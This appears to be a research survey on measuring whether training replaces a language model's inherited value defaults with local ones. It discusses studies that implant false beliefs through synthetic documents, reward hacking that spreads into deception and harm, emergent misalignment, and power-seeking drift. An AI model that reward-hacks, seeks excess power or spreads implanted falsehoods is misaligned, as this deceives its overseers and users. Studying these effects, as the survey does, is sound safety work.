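No single test is decisive, for the reasons in the last column. Failing either of the first two is more informative than passing it, because if the new default disappears in English or in a practical task, the old one was never fully replaced.

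### Without a cue and in other languages

A question in Vietnamese suggests that the user is Vietnamese, because most people who write the language are. If an adapted model gives advice that reflects Vietnamese values when asked in Vietnamese but Californian values when asked in English, training has probably tied the local values to the language. That may suit the builder, but the old default remains. The test should therefore use languages that don't appear in the local data.

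In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) turned 10,000 statements from English-language party manifestos into 20,000 preference examples, then used DPO to train Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B towards either left-wing or right-wing answers. The English training moved opinions in German, French, Spanish and Italian about as much as in English. For Phi-3.5, the differences between languages were not significant on any of the eight policy issues tested, but Llama showed a significant difference on the welfare state after right-wing training.

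The appearance of the English shift in the other languages is weaker evidence of a deep change than it seems. Before any political training, the models that answered consistently had already given much the same opinions in all five languages, so even a shallow shift in English would probably have appeared in the others. The five languages are also Western and well represented in training data. The state-media effect that Waight and colleagues found also crossed languages, but most strongly between those with similar writing systems, so a default trained in Estonian or Vietnamese might not carry over as easily.

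### Choices that training did not cover

Weeber and colleagues also asked their models to write opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation. The models trained to lean right leaned less to the left than the originals, but nearly all still leaned left. Training on twenty thousand examples changed which statements the models agreed with more than it changed what they wrote.

Other work finds a gap between professed values and choices, similar to the one Nie and colleagues found between ratings and verdicts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) first asked models which of four actions best fitted a given value, then asked them to choose as a person who held that value. Even in scenarios where a model had identified the right action, its accuracy fell by up to 10 per cent when it chose in role. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models often fail to act on the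 values they endorse most, such as security and benevolence, and that reasoning before answering makes the mismatch slightly worse.

The test should include tasks that don't ask for an opinion. After training on answers about family duty, a developer could ask the model to draft a household budget for a couple in their forties, or a company's leave policy, and see whether ageing parents appear in the draft.

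### Whether models believe implanted facts

This kind of indirect test is most developed for facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Their main method was next-word training on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim (about 20 million tokens), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the claim in a system prompt and with editing the model's parameters directly.

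They measured three things:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim where nobody mentions it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment costs.
- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives a challenge. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
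- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal activity treats the claim as true. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims.

They also ran a stricter probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted falsehoods, 20 implanted truths and 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these and tested it on the one left out, to look for any single direction that would identify the falsehoods.

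| Kind of false claim | Example | Under questioning and challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | A golfer turned down a move to a rival tour | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Usually caught them |
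| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Usually caught them |

Models given the claims in a prompt used them widely but often dropped them in debate, and direct editing did poorly throughout. Models trained on documents kept most of their false beliefs even when the researchers made them reason for longer. But the model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it in physics problems and then correctly rejected it when asked to criticise a text containing it, so either test alone would have given the wrong impression.

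Belief in a false claim generally appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), and less plausible claims needed more. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, greater variety among them had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on answers to indirect ones. The probability the original model gave to the false claim explained about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures.

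### How far facts resemble values

Slocum and colleagues didn't test normative beliefs, so applying their results to national values takes some argument. The view that grown children should take in their parents contradicts nothing a model has learned about the world, and many people express it in pretraining text. It is therefore closer in plausibility to the golfer example than to the law of gravity, and a few million tokens of varied documents might be enough to implant it.

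A value default depends on what the Assistant character endorses, which a truth probe doesn't measure. A probe for values would have to separate statements the model endorses from statements it only attributes to other people. Robustness is also harder to interpret for values than for facts, because a model that changes its view on divorce after hearing a good argument may just be reasonable, whereas one that abandons a true fact under pressure has made a mistake.

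Values also occur in combinations that differ between countries, whereas the claims Slocum and colleagues studied were mostly isolated. There is now direct evidence that training on documents can change a model's stated views while leaving an old connection in place.

### What later training reveals

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this during reinforcement learning sometimes become deceptive or harmful elsewhere, apparently because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break this link in advance by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 56,000 documents, about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose weaknesses.

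The training worked, according to tests adapted from those for implanted facts. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept doing so in debate and rated its own hacks more favourably. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A sentence in the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable did prevent the harm in the original model.

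A model trained on a smaller corpus, 59 million tokens of documents stating that reward hackers prefer consequentialist ethics, became markedly more consequentialist when it also learned to reward hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can more easily add a link where none existed than override an old one. They worked with one model and one set of coding problems, and trained only a small set of added parameters, so a larger or better-designed corpus might still override an old link.

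This suggests a harder test for a national model: teach it something new and see what else changes. Suppose religious belief goes with support for low taxes in American surveys but not in Estonian ones. A developer could train the adapted model to express religious belief, using examples that never mention money, and then ask it about taxes. If its support for low taxes rises, the model is still inferring a person's other views from patterns in American text, even if its survey answers matched Estonian ones before the training.

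### Old values that survive general training

The best evidence on how much an inherited value can survive comes from reward models, which score answers in PPO. Each one starts as a language model, and its training on pairs of answers minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It used 54 versions of a question, half asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and half for the worst, and ranked words from a psychologists' dictionary by the scores the models gave them. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family").

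When ranking words for the greatest thing, Llama-based models placed agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five about communion and none about agency, while those for Llama-based models included 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency. Earlier work compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The Gemma-based model ranked "Love" first, while the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" first.

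The researchers then traced the difference backwards. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to these words, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions underneath. To compare two models over a whole vocabulary, they scored each word by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. The logarithms measure how strongly Llama favours the word relative to Gemma, and the weight keeps out words that neither model would use. A word with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 scores −0.44. One with p at a billionth and q at a millionth scores only about 0.000003, though Llama favours it a thousandfold. On the instruction-tuned versions, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, at 0.50, and "Love" had the lowest of any word, at −0.39. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models,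 and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether training could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues built their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and data. They used from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a collection called Unified Feedback, or about 77,000 from another called Skywork, and made two passes over each set. They plot the remaining gaps without listing values, so the results give an order but no exact rate of decline:

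| Reward models compared | Preference data | Gap between the base models after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback: 13,000, 27,000 or 53,000 pairs | Still present, but more data helped to reduce it |
| Llama and Gemma | Skywork: 77,000 pairs | Narrowed early in training, then stopped closing |
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback: 106,000 pairs | Largely gone |
| Qwen and Llama | Unified Feedback: 106,000 pairs | Still present |
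| Llama and Gemma, by another developer | A 632,000-pair mixture, then Skywork | Still large |

The source of the data made little difference. In the Skywork run, the gap shrank over roughly the first 64,000 pairs (4,000 updates of 16 pairs each), then levelled off before the model had finished its first pass through the data. The method used for the models in the last row was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the original model's preferences.

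Changing a value may take far fewer than 100,000 examples. The 100,000 used here were general preference pairs, and few of them can have had much to do with freedom or love. While checking their scoring formula, Christian and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on 360 question-and-answer examples that named ten words, such as "obedience", "duty" and "tradition", as the greatest thing. After 50 passes, the model answered every held-out version of the question with one of those words. The held-out versions were close rewordings, and the researchers didn't test whether the change lasted. Still, the contrast between 360 relevant examples and 100,000 general ones is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments, where relevance mattered more than volume.

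### From reward models to chat models

A reward model's preferences are not a chat model's defaults, but there is a definite link between them. In the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Christian and colleagues describe, the trained model's odds between answers a and b are

new odds = old odds × exp(β(r(a) − r(b)))

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. If a chat model starts out favouring "freedom" over "love" by 2 to 1, and the reward model multiplies those odds by 3, it ends at 6 to 1. A national builder who uses a Llama-based reward model on a Llama-based chat model may therefore apply the same foreign preference twice. With DPO, the preference enters only through the starting model. Christian and colleagues didn't train chat models with their reward models, and one-word answers are a long way from advice about a parent.

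In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chat models. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and coming across well. They trained Qwen and Llama chat models on two preference datasets, using DPO or PPO. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Both models moved in sensible directions for each dataset, but Qwen still gave more weight to being informative and Llama to coming across well.

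Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the persistent difference could come from Alibaba's and Meta's post-training as well as from pretraining. Either way, if a national builder starts from a finished chat model, general preference data will probably leave much of the foreign default unchanged.

### A reversal that depended on length

An adapted model's return to its old default after a handful of examples is unreliable evidence that it kept that default all along. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B in alternating rounds on risky and sensible answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. The risky advice made the model give harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. About 40 sensible examples then removed most of the harmful behaviour, and another full round of risky advice did not bring it back.

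The sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the model's misbehaviour seem extremely easy to remove and its good behaviour extremely hard to undo. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and they could push the model back into misbehaviour after realigning it.

Local answers often differ from a foreign chatbot's in length, tone and layout, so the same thing could happen in a test of national values. The examples used to restore the old default should match the local ones in everything except stance. Liu and colleagues' tests of training history also used 40 examples, but length is less of a worry there because the models answered with option numbers.

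Even with matched examples, a quick return to the old behaviour is hard to interpret if the new data demonstrate that behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested every pairing of twelve sources of misalignment with twelve sets of aligned data in Qwen2.5 14B. Most of the aligned sets reduced misbehaviour to a low level, whether or not they were related to its cause. The model may have retained its old, well-behaved Assistant persona, or it may have learned good behaviour again from the aligned examples.

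### Would a rewritten model be just as easy to retrain?

A sceptic can go further and argue that easy reversal is no evidence that the old values remained. Fine-tuning on a thousand partisan answers moved GPT-3.5 well to the right, and nobody infers that it had conservative values before the training. If fine-tuning can move a model almost anywhere, a model whose values really had been rewritten would also move back quickly.

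Quick relearning is evidence that an old default remains only if the model relearns it faster than it learns something it never had. Psychologists have long tested memory this way. A person who seems to have forgotten a list of words may relearn it faster than a new list, and the time saved is evidence of a remaining trace. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models that had switched from one language to another, as a child adopted abroad does. When retrained on their first language, these models needed fewer updates than control models to reach a set accuracy.

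In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a pretrained robot-control model that seemed to have forgotten a task recovered its best performance in under 10 per cent of the original training steps. But a model without pretraining often needed as many steps as the first time, or more, so some networks do lose what they learned.

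For values, let N_old be the number of examples that returns the adapted model to its foreign default, and N_new the number that moves it to an equally distant default it has never had, such as a Brazilian one. The relevant quantity is

advantage = N_new / N_old

An advantage above 1 may only reflect familiarity, because American views fill so much of the pretraining text that any model might learn them faster than Brazilian ones. A control for this could be a copy of the same base model that was trained on the local answers from the start and never went through the foreign developer's assistant training. Suppose the adapted model needs 200 examples to learn American views and 1,000 to learn Brazilian ones, an advantage of 5, while the control needs 500 and 1,000, an advantage of 2. The old default is then 2.5 times easier to restore than familiarity would explain. If both models had an advantage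 of 2, the test would give no evidence that the foreign developer's assistant training had a lasting effect.

This control can't isolate values that come from pretraining, since both copies had the same pretraining. Isolating them would take a second base model trained on a different balance of text, which is affordable only at a small scale. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments also lack this comparison, because they measured the return to an opposite stance but not a move to an unrelated one.

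A simpler answer to the sceptic is to retrain the model on data that don't contain the old values. A model can't learn a view on divorce from exercises in punctuation, so if its former view returns after them, it must have kept that view in some form. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites work in which knowledge that a model had apparently unlearned returned after brief training on loosely related material. In the paper's own experiments, mathematical ability that had seemed lost came back after training on format alone, which would be harder to explain as relearning. It also notes that edits trained on paraphrases survive later fine-tuning better than others, so a varied local dataset should do better on this test than a repetitive one.

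A model can keep a trace of an old value without acting on it, much as someone adopted abroad as a baby may relearn their first language unusually fast but can't speak it before then. The trace matters to developers mainly because the next routine update could bring back the old default.

### When the model loses its characters

An adapted model could also resist returning to its old default because training has damaged its ability to play any character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this damage in four large models from OpenAI and Alibaba. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, as a control, separately on secure code. Every version then answered 30 moral questions ten times as each of 100 characters.

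After training on insecure code, the characters' answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 per cent of the time at first, 73 per cent after insecure code and 48 per cent after secure code. The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente define robustness as

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

with the average taken over every combination of character and question. It fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in the spread of repeated answers. But it also fell by 60 per cent after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning as such. A gentler recipe with sound medical advice still cost two Qwen models 26 per cent.

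Ordinary capability tests would have missed this. None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed simple rating instructions perfectly. Inside one Qwen model, the activity for different characters varied along fewer directions than before. A measure of the number of directions fell by 10.5 per cent in the final layer, about 7 percentage points more than the change in the control, but the difference was tiny when averaged over all layers.

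Insecure code is an odd substitute for local data, and nobody has shown the same collapse after national fine-tuning. In the survey-trained models that gave nearly one answer for every country, the characters became more alike, whereas Costa and Vicente's moved further apart. Either kind of model could stop sounding American without becoming reliably local. A builder can check for this by having the model answer the same questions repeatedly as an American, a local person and several others, before and after adaptation. If every character has become erratic, the loss of the American default is damage and doesn't show whether local values have replaced it.

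## Experiments that look for a threshold

If enough local data can change a model's values, there should be some amount at which this happens. Several experiments have looked for critical amounts of data, but "threshold" has different meanings across them. A detection threshold is the smallest amount whose effect a test can distinguish from noise, so a better test lowers it. A jump is a narrow range of amounts over which behaviour changes much faster than it does above or below that range. A point of no return is an amount beyond which restoring the old default is no easier than instilling any other.

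A threshold would show that training had rewritten the model's values only if, beyond it, the model returned to its foreign default no more easily than it learned an unfamiliar one. A model could change detectably, even abruptly, without meeting this test.

### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a builder tests a model on ten questions, each with a local and a foreign answer, and every 1,000 local training examples raise the probability of the local answer by 8 percentage points. These invented results show what happens when the builder counts only the model's more probable answer to each question:

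| Local examples | Average probability of the local answer | Local answers counted, all questions starting at 30% | Local answers counted, questions starting at 12% to 48% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 54% | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 4,000 | 62% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 70% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

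The model changes at a steady rate throughout, but the scoring can make the change look sudden. If the questions all start at a probability of 30 per cent, the builder sees no effect from 2,000 examples and a complete conversion at 3,000. If they start at different probabilities, the same scoring gives a smooth rise. Reporting the probabilities themselves shows the steady change in both cases.

Cut-offs in a judge model's scores have a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main test with the cut-off for a misaligned answer set at values from 50 to 90. The misalignment rates changed with the cut-off, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning held across four models and three tasks. Comparisons between models are therefore fairly reliable, but the dose at which misalignment appears to begin may depend on the cut-off the researchers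 chose.

Averaging across questions can also hide real jumps. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, then tested it with a system prompt about coding. On average, misaligned answers became steadily more common as the share of insecure code rose. But on some questions they peaked at an intermediate share or appeared abruptly above a certain share. Some of these irregularities could be chance, since there were only three training runs per share. Still, a national model's views on divorce and on religion might well change at different amounts of local data.

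### A jump in learned facts

The best evidence of a real jump concerns factual knowledge. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models from the open Pythia family on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, in wording that varied each time it appeared. They then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

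A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25 per cent of the training mixture, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero at shares up to 30 per cent but reached 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. Accuracy also jumped as model size increased with the share held fixed.

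The jump appeared in the models' loss, which is a continuous measure, as well as on the test, which required exact answers, so scoring doesn't explain it. Longer training barely helped. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long at a share of 20 per cent, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times, and it still recalled almost none.

They explain the jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the total prediction error most. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and F(M) the lowest loss that a model of capacity M can reach on web text. Storing the facts is worthwhile only when

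r · p > (1 − r) · (−F′(M))

The left side is the gain from using one more unit of capacity for the facts, and the right side is the gain from using it for web text. All the biographies are equally common, so they all become worth storing at once. A larger model has less left to gain from web text, so the jump happens at a lower share.

If the loss on web text falls with capacity as M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is roughly

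f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They measured an exponent of 1.152, which means a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar relationship for real facts in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact is.

They also ran a version closer to what national builders do, in which they continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on general text mixed with Wikipedia biographies. The model learned slowly when biographies made up 10 or 15 per cent of the mix. At 20 per cent, its performance on general text declined so much that they stopped the run after 20 billion tokens. At 10 per cent, discarding half the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned, because each remaining fact appeared twice as often. Adding short summaries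 of the key facts, equal to 30 per cent of the original biographies' length, raised the number about twentyfold.

### Would norms behave like facts?

The capacity argument would apply to a country's norms only if they took up a meaningful amount of the model's capacity and the model could not infer one norm from another. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million unrelated facts, while a country's answers to ten survey questions take about 33 bits, which any model has room for. Real opinions also tend to go together, so a model can infer some from others.

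The norms would also need to be about equally common in the text. If some appear often and others rarely, the model needs different amounts of data to learn them, and its average score rises gradually. Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be less visible in such varied data. This fits Takase and Honda's finding that Japanese cultural knowledge rose smoothly with the amount of Japanese training. Finally, a newspaper archive contains opposing arguments, unlike the biographies, which never contradict one another.

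Broad stances on religion or divorce don't meet these conditions, but the detailed customs of a small country might, such as who should speak first at a funeral. If a custom is too rare in the mixture, the model may never learn it however long the training runs, and instruction data would then have no well-informed local character to bring out. A threshold in knowledge could therefore indirectly limit a change in values.

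The threshold is probably low for an 8-billion-parameter model. Scaling up the 410-million-parameter result with the measured exponent suggests that a share of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent would be enough for the same 1.28 million biographies. This is a rough extrapolation from small models trained from scratch, and a national corpus contains far more distinct facts. Still, the EstLLM mixture was 24 per cent Estonian, so a model trained on it should easily learn common local knowledge.

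### A dose curve with known detection limits

Disposition drift is a change in how a model tends to behave, such as how readily it accepts human oversight. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan varied the share with subtly harmful answers from 0 to 100 per cent and kept the questions and the amount of training the same.

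The main test used 30 non-medical questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would seek more resources, access or influence than its task required. Kaplan compared every model with a version trained only on correct medical advice, to separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself. Each model also answered every question twice, to show how much its results varied when nothing had changed.

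The study defines its detection limit as the smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. The limit was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. These are the changes in the share of acceptable answers:

| Harmful share of training examples | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
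|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seems to have a threshold between 75 and 90 per cent. With reasoning off, the same trained models show a steady decline that starts at much lower doses. The apparent threshold therefore depends on whether reasoning is on, and training begins to change the model well below it.

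In a separate run at a harmful share of 75 per cent, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing it from 20.9 points to 4.7. One explanation is that the training answers contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answered directly. Another is that reasoning allowed the developer's original safety training to influence the answers again. Reasoning also raised every version's score towards the top of the scale, which left less room for differences, but Kaplan argues that this can't account for a gap as large as 30 points.

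National builders could run into the same problem. If they train a reasoning model on short local answers with no reasoning, a local default may appear when the model answers directly but largely disappear when it reasons first, so they should test both settings.

At 25 per cent with reasoning off, the drift was 4.7 points, below the detection limit of 8.0 for that comparison, so the test couldn't establish whether there was a real change. Halving the limit takes four times as many questions, so detecting a change of 4.7 points reliably would take about 87 questions instead of 30. The evidence was clearer in a more direct test at the same dose, where the model gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice.

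Measurements of Qwen's internal activity also changed gradually. An indicator of power-seeking had moved 20 per cent of the way to its final value when 25 per cent of the answers were harmful, and 71 per cent of the way when 75 per cent were. However, training on correct advice had already moved the indicator by about twice as much as the harmful answers added.

### A change inside the model before it shows

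Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also fixed the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones, this time with GPT-4o. The share at which broad misbehaviour appeared depended on the kind of bad example. It was 25 per cent for subtly wrong health advice but 75 per cent for insecure code.

A judge model rated answers from 1 to 5 for how malicious they were, and only ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned, so the scoring left out mild changes. To look for earlier signs, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned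 models.

This feature's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Training had therefore begun to change the model well before the apparent threshold in behaviour. The result also supports persona selection. The researchers had built the autoencoder from the base model's activity on pretraining text, so the character was evidently there before fine-tuning, which only made it more active.

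They then tried to reverse the change in a model trained on 6,000 examples, all of them insecure code. Just 35 updates of four examples each lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent with secure code and 0.5 per cent with correct health advice.

The two kinds of retraining left the model in different states, though. After retraining on health advice, the toxic persona feature fell but stayed above its original level. That model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples had suppressed the broad misbehaviour without fully undoing the earlier training. A general update could likewise remove a national model's local default from its answers but leave a trace of it in the model.

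Wang and colleagues didn't compare how quickly the model returned to good behaviour with how quickly it learns an unfamiliar default, so we can't tell from the speed of this return whether the bad examples had taken the model past a point of no return.

### Values described as locked by pretraining

A builder would have a reason to pay for continued pretraining if no cheaper method could change some values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, propose a way to identify such values. They score models on Schwartz's ten basic values and try to change each one with increasingly expensive methods, starting with a prompt, then step-by-step reasoning, then fine-tuning by supervised training or preference optimisation. If none of these shifts a value by more than a set cut-off, they call the value "pre-train locked" and prescribe continued pretraining.

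The cut-off is based on the typical difference between countries on a single value in the World Values Survey. This is sensible, since a shift smaller than ordinary national differences may not matter much. However, the rule considers only the size of a shift, so a large enough shift away from the target would also pass.

Of the 20 combinations of model and value they tested, only one came out as locked, tradition in Qwen 2.5 7B. They repeated the test with a second dataset as validation:

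| Method | Shift in tradition, first test | Shift in tradition, validation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt | 0.192 | 0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.227 | not reported |
| Preference optimisation | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Continued pretraining | not reported | not reported |

The classification of tradition as locked depends on a narrow margin. The paper's other classifications imply a cut-off between 0.240 and 0.263 in the first test, but between 0.197 and 0.215 in the validation. Under the validation's cut-off, tradition would not have counted as locked, because supervised fine-tuning shifted it by 0.227.

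The validation also adds little evidence about training. It leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which came closest to the cut-off, and its preference optimisation figures are identical to the first test's for all 20 combinations. The paper therefore has no new evidence that fine-tuning can't move its one locked value, yet it counts that value as correctly predicted.

Zhang and colleagues describe how to select text for continued pretraining but don't report that training on it shifted the model's values. They label a value "locked" when cheaper methods fall short, without showing that continued pretraining would change it. Their scheme also treats fine-tuning as a single step regardless of the number of examples, although a larger or better-matched set might have closed a gap of a few hundredths. This evidence doesn't justify paying for billions of tokens of text to change a model's attitude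 to tradition.

### Share and absolute amount

Many studies look for a critical share of the data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) examines what proportion of incorrect fine-tuning examples a model can tolerate. Kaplan's and Wang's experiments also vary the share, but keep the total fixed at 6,000 examples. Raising the share of bad examples from 25 to 75 per cent therefore triples their number, from 1,500 to 4,500, and cuts the number of good ones by two-thirds. The results can't show whether the share or the number of bad examples caused the change.

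Under the Bayesian account of persona selection, only the number of local examples matters if the other data are neutral. If the other data favour the foreign character, the outcome depends mainly on the share of examples that are local. In a large dataset, the threshold is close to 50 per cent when local and contrary examples are equally distinctive.

This account predicts a very abrupt switch. With 6,000 examples, even starting odds and a likelihood ratio of 1.01 for local and contrary examples alike, the probability of the local character would rise from about 8 per cent when 48 per cent of the examples are local to about 92 per cent when 52 per cent are. Kaplan's curve with reasoning off instead declines gradually as the harmful share rises from 25 to 100 per cent. Either the examples carried far less independent evidence than one would expect from their number, or the models weren't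 simply switching between two fixed characters and may have learned to give both kinds of answers in rough proportion to the data. Liu and colleagues' results with mixtures of opposing opinions fall in between, with most of the change on new questions occurring between shares of 30 and 70 per cent.

When opinions are mixed with general tasks, the number of relevant examples seems to matter more than their share of the training set. A thousand partisan answers shifted Llama even when they made up 2 per cent of the set. For facts, Gu and colleagues argue that frequency in the mixture is decisive, because everything in it competes for the same capacity. A builder may therefore need a higher share of local text to teach rare customs, but only a fixed number of examples to change a stance the model can already express.

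Four small training runs could separate share from number:

| Local answers | Contrary answers | Neutral exercises | Local share of the opinions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,500 | 500 | 16,000 | 75% |
| 1,500 | 4,500 | 12,000 | 25% |
| 4,500 | 1,500 | 12,000 | 75% |
| 4,500 | 13,500 | 0 | 25% |

Every run has 18,000 examples, with neutral exercises making up the remainder. The two models at 75 per cent should behave alike if the share of local answers decides the outcome, while the two trained on 1,500 local answers should behave alike if the number does.

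To look for a point of no return, the builder would then have to retrain each model towards its old foreign default and, separately, towards an unfamiliar one. If larger local doses made the old default steadily harder to restore, until it was no easier to train in than the unfamiliar one, that would be evidence of rewriting. Christian and colleagues varied the dose from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs and saw an inherited difference shrink, but they didn't test whether it would come back. Ji and colleagues tested reversal after first doses of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and the models given larger doses reversed faster.
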